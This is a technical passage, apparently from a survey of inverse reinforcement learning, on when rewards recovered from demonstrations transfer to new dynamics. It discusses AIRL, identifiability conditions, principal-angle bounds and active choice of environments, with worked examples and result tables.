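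The last of these seems to be the explanation, because Skalse and Abate's proof adds ever larger multiples of a misleading reward, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem assumes a limit on how large rewards can be. Without that limit, $D$ would be infinite and their bound would guarantee nothing.

We can test this on the two doors. Suppose the rooms in the target environment are swapped without warning on 1% of visits. Going right is then better than going left by $1 - 2qx$ according to the recovered reward, where $q$ is the probability of a swap. The table gives the probability of reaching the good room.

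| Recovered value of the good room ($x$) | No swaps | Swapped on 1% of visits | Always swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 73% | 76% | 0% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 (the demonstrator's reward) | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 69% | 100% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 1% | 100% |

The first column is the same throughout because all these rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. In the column for rare swaps, the rewards with $x$ between −10 and 10 lead to nearly the right behaviour, and the extreme ones don't. For any probability of a swap, however small, some value of $x$ is large enough to send the learner left. If we forbid large values, a sufficiently small change is safe. Some of the figures are higher than for the demonstrator's reward because an inflated reward makes the learner more decisive, in whichever direction the error favours, and not because the learner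 understands the task better.

The limit has the same effect on redistribution. Suppose drivers miss the exit 10% of the time in the source, as before, but 9% of the time in the target. To make trying for the exit look worse by 1 in the target while averaging zero in the source, the reward has to be −10 for making the exit and 90 for missing it. If the rate only falls to 9.9%, the rewards have to be −100 and 900. Smaller changes require more extreme rewards to produce the same difference, so any limit on reward size rules out the worst cases for small changes.

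This also works in general. Suppose that $\hat r$ and $r_E$ differ by at most $d$ for every state and action. Apart from its sign, the potential $\Phi$ is a discounted sum of such differences, so its magnitude is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. If the change of dynamics redirects a share $p$ of an action's outcomes to other states, the error for that action is at most $2\gamma pd/(1-\gamma)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the average shortfall per step is at most twice the largest error left after removing harmless shaping. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is therefore at most $36p$ per step, or 0.036 if one outcome in a thousand is redirected.

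The limit on size therefore explains most of the disagreement, but not all of it. Skalse and Abate's first theorem requires the same optimal policies, which a limit on size can't guarantee. Suppose the good room is worth only 0.1 and swaps happen on 1% of visits. A recovered reward that gives 10 for being in the good room and −9.9 for going right fits the visits and stays within a limit of 10. In the target environment, it makes going left look better by 0.1, although going right is really better by 0.098. The learner therefore prefers the wrong direction, which is a complete failure by a measure that compares only rankings but does little harm by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure, because a wrong choice loses at most 0.098.

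The same two researchers had earlier proved that exact transfer to every environment near the source is impossible unless the set of allowed rewards has fewer dimensions, for example because rewards depend only on the state. Their later guarantee is consistent with this result because it allows a small loss, and it holds for bounded rewards and small changes to the environment.

### How small is small?

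Even in a small problem, the theorem covers only tiny changes to the environment. Take a problem the size of FrozenLake, with 16 states and four actions, and let $\gamma = 0.9$, the temperature be 1 and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then $D$ is 8, and in the most favourable case, where every policy visits all states equally often, $\eta$ is 0.000625. With perfect data and the bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give for the angle, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 per step only if we redirect no more than about 3 in 100,000 of the outcomes of a single action. The simpler argument above gives the same guarantee when we redirect nearly 3 in 1,000 of the outcomes of every action at once.

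With imperfect data, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. For the same problem, its formula gives a $\sigma$ of about $3\times10^{-20}$. Guaranteeing the same shortfall would require the demonstrator to be optimal for the recovered reward to within about $5\times10^{-25}$, which no real dataset could establish. The number is so small because a soft-optimal demonstrator may take very bad actions extremely rarely. A recovered reward can then be badly wrong about those actions and still fit the data almost perfectly, but it might make one of them look attractive in the target environment.

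Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these worst-case conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they leave open how much a better analysis could improve the constants. Recovered rewards may transfer much better in practice than the bound suggests, but we can't conclude that from the theorem or from how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

The temperature also affects how much protection a limit on reward size can give, because a soft-optimal agent's behaviour depends on the size of the reward relative to the temperature. If a demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 9,999 times out of 10,000, the actions' total values must differ by 9.2 times the temperature. The set of allowed rewards has to be large enough to include such differences, and a larger set also contains more misleading rewards. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a careful demonstrator than for one who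 makes frequent mistakes, even though the careful one would seem ideal to learn from.

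## Does restricting the reward to states make it transfer?

The visitor in the two-door example goes right 73% of the time, but we can't tell from this how much of the reward is for going right and how much is for being in the good room. If we only allow rewards on states, all of it has to be for the room. That matches the demonstrator's actual reward, so it still works after someone swaps the rooms.

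In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built this restriction into AIRL, a method for large environments with unknown dynamics. AIRL is the point of comparison in most later work on transfer.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL uses the discriminator that links guided cost learning to GANs, but applies it to single actions instead of whole paths:

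$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and only $f$ has to be learned. As before, training against this discriminator makes the learner soft-optimal for $f$, at a temperature of 1.

If training succeeds, the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. That requires $e^{f}$ to equal $\pi_E$, so

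$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) .$$

The right-hand side is the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the soft value of the state. An unrestricted $f$ therefore converges to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. A learner trained on this reward repeats the old behaviour in every environment.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) .$$

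The function $g$ is the recovered reward, and the remaining terms are potential shaping with $h$ as the potential. If the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state and every action has a single outcome, the advantage has the same form, $r_E(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, so $g$ can match the reward while $h$ matches the value function. After training, engineers discard $h$ and train the new learner on $g$.

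In the door example, the soft values are 1 in the good room, 0 in the bad room and $\log(e+1) = 1.31$ in the hall. Going right has an advantage of $0 + 1 - 1.31 = -0.31$, which is the logarithm of 73%. The preference for the right-hand door comes entirely from $h$, because $g$ gives the hall a reward of 0 whichever way the visitor goes.

The match can't be exact when outcomes are random, because $h(s')$ varies with the outcome and the demonstrator's policy doesn't. In that case, Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Their proof that $g$ recovers the demonstrator's reward, up to a constant, covers only deterministic environments.

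### Why the states have to be linked

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the demonstrator's reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their first theorem assumes that the demonstrator's reward and the recovered reward depend only on the state and produce the same soft-optimal policy in the source environment. If that environment also satisfies their decomposability condition, the two rewards differ only by a constant, so the recovered reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

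The condition is that the environment is decomposable, which means that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

To see why the proof needs this, recall that two rewards on states and actions with the same soft-optimal policy differ by averaged shaping:

$$\hat r(s) - r_E(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

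The left-hand side doesn't contain the action, so the average potential of the next state must be the same whichever action the demonstrator takes. If every action has one outcome, all the states reachable in one step from $s$ must have the same potential. The links extend this equality to every state, and a constant $\Phi$ only adds a constant to the reward.

The argument fails without these links. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can add 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from every black one without affecting the robot's behaviour, because it alternates between colours whatever it does. But if the target environment lets the robot stand still, a learner trained on the altered reward can collect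 an extra 0.9 per step by staying on a white square. Letting the demonstrator stand still in the source environment would have prevented this, because it would have linked each square to its neighbours.

The second theorem is a converse. If the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, then any reward disentangled from all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This is true of rewards on states and actions, because when every action has the same consequences, the demonstrator chooses completely at random, and a reward that favoured one action would change that. But Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, where it is false. The reward for entering the good room is a counterexample, since it depends on the next state but transfers to any dynamics with the same discount factor.

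### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward, while the version that allowed rewards on actions recovered a shaped advantage. When the researchers replaced the dynamics with new random ones, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, and the other reward led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

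In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go around on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged ant. Fu and colleagues recovered a reward from a normal ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of the front legs and trained a new policy. The normal ant had run sideways, but the disabled one learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no policy copied from the normal ant could have contained. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, only 41% of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. A GAIL policy carried over from the normal ant scored −58.8.

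The restriction to states wasn't enough by itself. A version of guided cost learning that evaluated whole trajectories scored −43.4 on the disabled ant with a state-only reward and −44.8 without the restriction. Fu and colleagues found that this method learned poor rewards even for the original task. They also had to keep training AIRL's discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, because a reward fitted only to the learner's latest behaviour would have made it hard to train a new policy from scratch.

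In the maze and ant experiments, $g$ was only a weighted sum of the state variables, although $h$ was a neural network. Such a simple reward can encode little detail about a particular gait, so we can't tell from these results whether a large reward network would transfer as well.

### When outcomes are random

The proof of the first theorem has a gap. When outcomes are random, the average potential of the next state must be the same for every action, but the individual states can have different potentials.

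Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C. From any room, one action leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability, so all three rooms are linked. A demonstrator who values A at 1 and the other rooms at 0 behaves exactly like one who values C at 1 and the others at 0, because no action changes the odds of A relative to C. Both rewards depend only on the state. If the demonstrator values A but the learner is trained on the reward for C, the learner will prefer a new door that leads straight to C.

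Cao and colleagues give a condition that handles this correctly. A state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, from every state, is the same for every action. In the example, a function that is 1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C also has this property, so the condition fails. They also show that the simpler test of linked states is exact when every action has a single outcome, or when each state has at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

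The 16-state experiments don't fall into either case if the random dynamics allow every transition, but they should still satisfy the general condition. Comparing three actions with the fourth in each state gives 48 equations for 16 potentials. Because the probabilities are drawn at random, the only solutions are almost certainly constant potentials.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the linked-states condition with one on the rank of a matrix. They average the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's actions to get a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, and require the rank of $\mathbf{P} - I$ to be one less than the number of states. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the three-room example the rank is 2, as required, yet the data can't distinguish A from C. Averaging over actions discards the comparisons between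 actions, which are the only evidence about the demonstrator's preferences. Even an environment with a single action can satisfy the rank condition, although the demonstrator never makes a choice in it.

A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), proves that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the rank condition, and concludes that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm, not AIRL's design. This may be right for random environments with two or more actions, which would almost always meet Cao and colleagues' condition too. But real environments have structure, as the chessboard does, and identification can fail in them.

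### A demonstrator who cares about effort

All these guarantees assume that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, but people also care about actions. A driver may dislike sharp braking, and a robot's designer may want it to use little power.

Suppose the two rooms are equally pleasant but the left-hand door is heavy, and pushing it gives the visitor a reward of −1. The visitor again goes right 73% of the time. A state-only reward can explain this only by giving the right-hand room a reward 1 higher than the left-hand room. After someone swaps the rooms, a learner trained on this reward goes left 73% of the time, pushing the heavy door to reach a room that is no better. The reward for going right, which failed in the original example, would have transferred correctly here. Restricting the reward to states assumes that the visitor's preference is for a room and not for an action,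 which the data can't confirm and which is false in this example.

The data sometimes reveal that it is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function $v$ of the state satisfies

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a_0)\big)\,v(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed action used for comparison. The left-hand side measures how much the demonstrator prefers $a$ to $a_0$, and the right-hand side is how much of that preference the next states can explain. If a light door and a heavy door led to the same room, the right-hand side would be zero, so a preference for the light door would rule out every state-only reward. With one door to each room there is only one equation, which always has a solution, and the effort goes undetected.

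Larger problems usually provide a stricter test because they have more equations than unknowns. But the equations will never hold exactly when we estimate the policy from limited data, so we have to choose how large a mismatch to tolerate. If the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $v$ that comes closest to satisfying the equations. The resulting reward still fits the behaviour perfectly and depends on actions as little as possible, in a least-squares sense. But it may still attribute some of the demonstrator's preferences about actions to the states.

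Restricting the reward to states can lower the learner's score even when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' ordinary imitation tests, a simulated swimmer scored 136 with a state-only reward and 139 with a reward on states and actions. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with the reward on states and actions, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

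### Later tests

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) recovers a state-only reward without a shaping term. It trains a soft-optimal policy for the current reward, compares how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each state, and raises the reward along trajectories through states that the policy visits too rarely. Its guarantee of transfer relies on Fu and colleagues' first theorem, so it has the same gap when outcomes are random.

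On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and a maximum-entropy method with a state-only neural network scored 145.5, compared with 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. This suggests that AIRL's special discriminator isn't necessary for transfer. Ni and colleagues' scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those in the original AIRL paper, and Zeng and colleagues' 2022 comparison also gives 130.3 for AIRL. The later papers probably copied this figure, so we should count it as one result, not three.

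Ni and colleagues ran their own version of AIRL on four ordinary imitation tasks, and it never scored more than 19% of what the demonstrator did, despite extensive tuning. They also point out that AIRL's updates match those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning only once training has reached the optimum, so the theory doesn't show that training will get there.

Zhang and colleagues got much better imitation from AIRL on three of the same four tasks. Both groups trained the learner with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that includes an entropy bonus and reuses old data. But Zhang and colleagues updated the policy several times per discriminator update and used a million recorded steps, while Ni and colleagues used at most 16 trajectories. AIRL's performance evidently depends heavily on such details.

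For transfer, Zhang and colleagues recommend recovering the reward in the source environment with proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour. They then trained new policies on the recovered reward with soft actor-critic in five tests, three with altered mazes and two with altered ants. In all five, these policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards recovered with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. If these results hold up, much of the original shortfall on the disabled ant may have come from the training algorithms.

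Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They calculate that the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the source policy, but they assume that the demonstrator's objective has no such bonus. If the demonstrator and the learner are both soft-optimal at the same temperature, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, the extra term disappears.

*oIRL*, a 2020 paper on learning separate rewards for parts of a task, reports another run of AIRL on altered ants. AIRL scored 134.3 with one leg shortened, compared with 335.4 for the true reward, and −11.6 with all the legs doubled in length, compared with 142.9. These scores are weak evidence about the reward, because the researchers ran the trained policy on the altered ants without retraining it.

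All of these tests used simulated demonstrators with goals that a state-only reward can express, such as reaching a place or running forwards. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) instead used 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They recovered rewards by several methods and trained new policies from scratch on each reward. AIRL's state-only $g$ produced the best policies. With an unrestricted $f$, the new policies reached their destinations in 59.1% of episodes, about the same as with a frozen GAIL discriminator (61.7%). This is good evidence that separating out the shaping gives a reward that is easier to train on. But the waters and dynamics stayed the same, so the study doesn't test whether the reward still works when actions have different effects.

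## Does watching the demonstrator in several environments make the reward transfer?

Suppose we watch the visitor with the two doors again after someone has swapped the rooms. Before the swap, the visitor goes right 73% of the time, so the right-hand door and the good room together are worth 1 more than the left-hand door and the bad room. After the swap, the visitor goes left 73% of the time, so the left-hand door and the good room are worth 1 more than the right-hand door and the bad room. Adding the two equations shows that the good room is worth 1 more than the bad one, and subtracting them shows that the doors are worth the same.

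If the visitor had only been avoiding a heavy left-hand door, they would have gone right 73% of the time on both occasions, and by the same calculation we would have attributed the whole difference to the doors. So we no longer have to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The behavior in each environment is consistent with a different set of rewards, and the demonstrator's reward must be in both sets. This works only if the reward stays the same while the environment changes, so we need to watch either one person in both environments or two people who want the same things.

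### When two environments are enough

In any one environment, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward except for an arbitrary value function. With two environments we have two policies, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, and two unknown value functions, $v_0$ and $v_1$. Both must give the same reward, so we can set the two formulas equal:

$$\big(v_0 - \gamma P^0 v_0\big) - \big(v_1 - \gamma P^1 v_1\big) = \lambda\log\pi_1 - \lambda\log\pi_0 .$$

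The right-hand side is known. Each state and action gives one equation, and each state has two unknowns. A problem the size of FrozenLake therefore has 64 equations and 32 unknowns, which is usually more than enough equations. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if every solution has a constant $v_0$ or $v_1$ when the right-hand side is set to zero.

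They didn't give a practical way to check this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a condition that a computer can test directly, and showed that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

$$\operatorname{rank}\,\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\; E-\gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|S|-1 .$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $E$ is a matrix that repeats each state's value once for every action. The columns of $E-\gamma P^0$ generate all the shaping terms that are harmless in environment 0, and those of $E-\gamma P^1$ do the same for environment 1. If the two environments shared no harmless terms, the rank would be $2|S|$. Each independent term they share lowers the rank by one. They always share the constants, so the condition means they share nothing else.

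Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in every one. The environments don't have to be very different. On a grid of 100 cells, the rank condition held when the demonstrators' moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

### A patient and an impatient demonstrator

The two demonstrators can also act in the same environment with different discount factors. A demonstrator with a discount factor of zero cares only about the immediate reward, so their choices show how rewards differ between actions in the same state. A more patient demonstrator's choices also depend on where the actions lead, which helps us compare rewards across states.

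Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They first fitted a reward to the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. Every run reproduced the policy almost perfectly but recovered the wrong reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth the size of those in the first runs.

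Rolland and colleagues found that two demonstrators with different discount factors are enough to identify a reward that can depend on actions, under exactly the condition that Cao and colleagues gave for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. The condition fails in the three-room example, where no action changes the odds of A relative to C. Different discount factors don't help there, because neither demonstrator can choose between A and C.

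Rolland and colleagues proved that any reward that fits two demonstrators with different discount factors is also safe at every other discount factor if at least one action commutes with all the others. An action commutes with another if taking them in either order leads to the same outcome. Waiting commutes with every action if it leaves the state unchanged.

We have to know both discount factors, though, and people's discount factors are hard to measure. Changing the dynamics is often easier, especially in a laboratory or a simulator.

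### What no number of demonstrators can show

Some parts of a reward can't be recovered however many environments we use. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the driver can't influence. Adding 5 to the reward whenever it rains changes no decision in any city, so we can't learn from driving records whether the driver likes rain. Rolland and colleagues proved that if any variable evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables, no number of demonstrators identifies the reward up to a constant. Economic models contain many such variables, including customer demand and market prices.

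This needn't prevent transfer, because the learner can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues showed that every reward that fits two demonstrators trains an optimal learner in a third environment if and only if every shaping term that is harmless in both source environments is also harmless in the third. They tested this condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. Four demonstrators, each with a different mix of wind directions, were enough to train an optimal learner for any other mix, although the reward was never fully identified.

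They also used a standard model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 400 states, fully identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but observing two companies with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of only 552. The recovered reward still led to optimal behaviour when the fluctuations were 15 times as large as those of the more volatile company. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, observing the same two companies was enough to identify it exactly, including the constant.

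The guarantee depends on the learner, like the demonstrator, being unable to affect the variable. A small investor can't move the price of a share, so the investor's trades are consistent with a reward that includes any bonus for a high price. If the recovered reward contained such a bonus, a learner that traded enough to move the price might buy shares just to raise it.

### The negative of the right reward

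The rank condition assumes we know the demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example that meets the condition, but where slightly imperfect data can lead to recovering the exact negative of the true reward.

An agent moves between a good room, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad room, which gives 0. At each step it can wait or leave, and its discount factor is 0.9. In one source environment, the next room is the bad one with probability 0.75 whichever action the agent takes. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that waiting in the bad room raises it to $0.25+\beta$.

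The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero. But if $\beta$ is 0.01, a soft-optimal demonstrator in the second environment waits in the bad room on 49.8% of occasions, while an agent with the negated reward, which prefers the bad room, waits there on 50.2%. In the first environment, both agents choose between their options with equal probability. We would need around 50,000 choices in the bad room for the difference between the two agents to reach even two standard errors. The demonstrator's behaviour is also within about 0.0001 of optimal for the negated reward, so an algorithm that stops when the fit is good could easily return the negated reward.

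In the target environment, an agent that waits in the bad room stays there, and every other choice leads to the good room. A learner trained on the negated reward waits in the bad room 96% of the time, whereas the demonstrator would leave 79% of the time. If the starting room is random, the learner loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2. (The formula printed for this environment puts the choice in the good room, where the loss would be only about 1.1. The published figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

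Cao and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem in 2021, noting that the equations for the two value functions can have a unique solution and still be so sensitive that small errors in the policies or dynamics ruin it. Checking the rank of estimated dynamics doesn't help, because random estimation errors tend to make the estimated matrix pass even if the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. When each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the true dynamics are certain to pass if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix used in the rank test exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This margin accounts for errors in the dynamics but not in the demonstrators' policies.

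### Measuring the angle between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In the example with two rooms and two actions, a reward consists of four numbers, or three dimensions if we ignore constant shifts. In that three-dimensional space, the rewards that perfectly fit one environment form a straight line through the demonstrator's reward. The second environment gives another line, which crosses the first at that reward. Imperfect data turn each line into a tube. The tubes' overlap is short if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long enough to include the negated reward.

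With more states, the lines become flat sets of higher dimension, and we need several angles, called principal angles, to describe how two sets are tilted relative to each other. To find them, we choose one direction from each set so that the angle between the two is as small as possible, record that angle, and repeat the search among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The next one, $\theta_2$, is the angle at which the tubes cross, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

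Suppose each demonstrator is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the recovered reward in its own environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first show that the recovered reward is then within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of the line, or flat set, of rewards that fit each environment perfectly. By trigonometry, it is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}\,/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ of the demonstrator's reward, ignoring constants. The shortfall in any environment is at most the square of this distance divided by $2\eta$, which gives

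$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)} .$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the same as in their guarantee for a single demonstrator. This guarantee covers every change of dynamics at the same discount factor, while the single-demonstrator guarantee covered only targets close to the source. In the two-room example, $\theta_2$ is about 0.4 degrees when $\beta$ is 0.01, and dividing by $\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ multiplies the bound by about 98,000. When $\beta$ is at its maximum of 0.75, the angle is 36 degrees and the factor is 11.

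The other constants make the bound useless as a practical guarantee. In the earlier problem with 16 states, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 per step would require both demonstrators to be within about $10^{-24}$ of optimal for the recovered reward, even if their environments were at right angles. But the angle seems to predict which pairs of environments work better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered rewards from two simulated demonstrators on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. When the winds were stronger, the angle was larger, and the recovered reward was closer to the true one. It also transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

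### Choosing which environments to watch

If we can choose where to watch the demonstrator, we should pick environments where the rewards still in question would lead to different behavior. In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh showed that a learner who chooses the tasks can identify a state-only reward, up to a constant and a change of scale, if the demonstrator reveals a complete policy for each task. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) designed each new environment to be one where they expected their current reward estimate to perform worst. The rewards they learned transferred better than those learned from randomly chosen environments and required fewer demonstrations, but the method had no theoretical guarantee.

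In November 2026, Villin and colleagues published a method in which the learner has a fixed list of environments. In each round, it picks one, observes a few demonstrated trajectories there, and updates a single reward to fit all the demonstrations so far. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

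The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. It measures the information that an environment provides by the second derivative of the best achievable soft value:

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P^{*}(\theta) .$$

The first derivative is the vector of feature expectations, so the second derivative measures how much these expectations change when the weights change. If a small change in some weight would noticeably alter the demonstrator's behaviour, we can learn a lot about that weight from a few demonstrations. If the change would not alter the behaviour, as with potential shaping, the information is zero and we can't estimate the weight however much data we collect.

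At temperature 1, a single choice between two options provides $\pi(1-\pi)$ of information about the difference in their rewards, where $\pi$ is the probability of choosing one of them. The visitor who goes right 73% of the time provides 0.20 per visit. Someone who goes right 99.99% of the time provides only 0.0001, so we would learn more by watching that person somewhere with a harder choice.

After $k$ rounds, let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the sum of the information from the environments watched so far. The information gain of an environment is

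$$g_k(P) = \big\|\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\big\| .$$

This is the largest ratio, over all directions of the reward, of what the environment would reveal about a direction to what we already know about it. (If $\mathcal{H}_k$ has no inverse, we use a generalised inverse.) Villin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the shortfall in an environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment. So the environments where the current reward might transfer worst are also the most useful ones to watch the demonstrator in. This is because errors in a weight do harm only where behaviour depends on that weight, and there the demonstrator's behaviour reveals it.

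Calculating the information gains requires the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through the list and watches every environment equally often. Once its estimate of the weights is good enough, the learner uses it to calculate the information gains, and in each round it watches the environment with the highest gain.

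After $n$ rounds of $m$ trajectories each, the shortfall in any environment $P$, including those not on the list, is at most

$$\underbrace{\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\Big(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}\Big)}_{\text{shrinks with data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{O}\big(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\big)}_{\text{does not}} .$$

The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ leaves out constant factors, and $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out logarithms too. $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the environments on the list can identify together, and $d_\star$ is a related number that grows as the demonstrations get noisier. Doubling the number of trajectories roughly halves the shrinking term. The other term is a bias from directions that matter in the target but that no environment on the list can identify. It grows with $B_\theta$, the maximum size of the weights, and is zero when the target is on the list. To reduce the bias,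 we would have to add a different kind of environment, because neither better choices from the list nor more demonstrations can reduce it.

A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't otherwise weaken the guarantee. For simple cycling, the number of environments replaces $d_U$. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, cycling uses 99% of its demonstrations on the others.

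### Unsolvable mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Cycling through the mazes took 100 trajectories to reach a level of worst-case shortfall that active choice without a warm-up reached with 20. With a warm-up that used a third of the trajectories, active choice caught up after about 60. The proof needs the warm-up, but it slowed progress in these tests. They suggest that active choice may gather varied data from the start even without a warm-up, because it favours environments that reveal something new.

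The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes can be informative because a soft-optimal demonstrator that has room to move but can't reach any goal wanders completely at random, which shows that all the cells within reach are worth the same. In a solvable maze, a preference for some of the ordinary cells would be harder to separate from the attraction of the goals. But blocking the goals works only because the simulated demonstrator follows the model exactly, whereas a person who couldn't reach a goal might just stop walking.

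In other tests, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten were equivalent, every method did about equally well. When they differed by similar amounts, active choice selected them almost equally often. Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven, in which case it mostly selected five environments whose rewards transferred well to the rest and one that was unlike all the others.

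The theorem doesn't explain this last success. It predicts an advantage over cycling only if there are more environments than identifiable directions, and a problem with 20 states and five actions almost certainly has more than ten such directions.

### When copying works better

Villin and colleagues also took what each method had learned from 100 trajectories and tested it on 1,000 new random environments. The table gives the worst shortfall across those environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). The training environments differed either evenly or unevenly.

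| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, method of Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy imitating demonstrators in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy cloned from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
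| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The learner took the reward inferred from one environment and optimised it again for each new environment. Its worst result was worse than if it had simply copied the demonstrator's policy from the original environment. This undermines the usual argument for inferring rewards, which is that a learner can optimise a reward again when the environment changes.

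The theory of a single environment suggests why. Cloning amounts to choosing one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, and inverse reinforcement learning chooses another. The demonstrations give no reason to expect the inferred reward to transfer better. If it is wrong in the new environment, a learner that plans well will go out of its way to collect rewards that the demonstrator never cared about. More demonstrations wouldn't have solved this, since the methods that used one environment had largely stopped improving as demonstrations were added.

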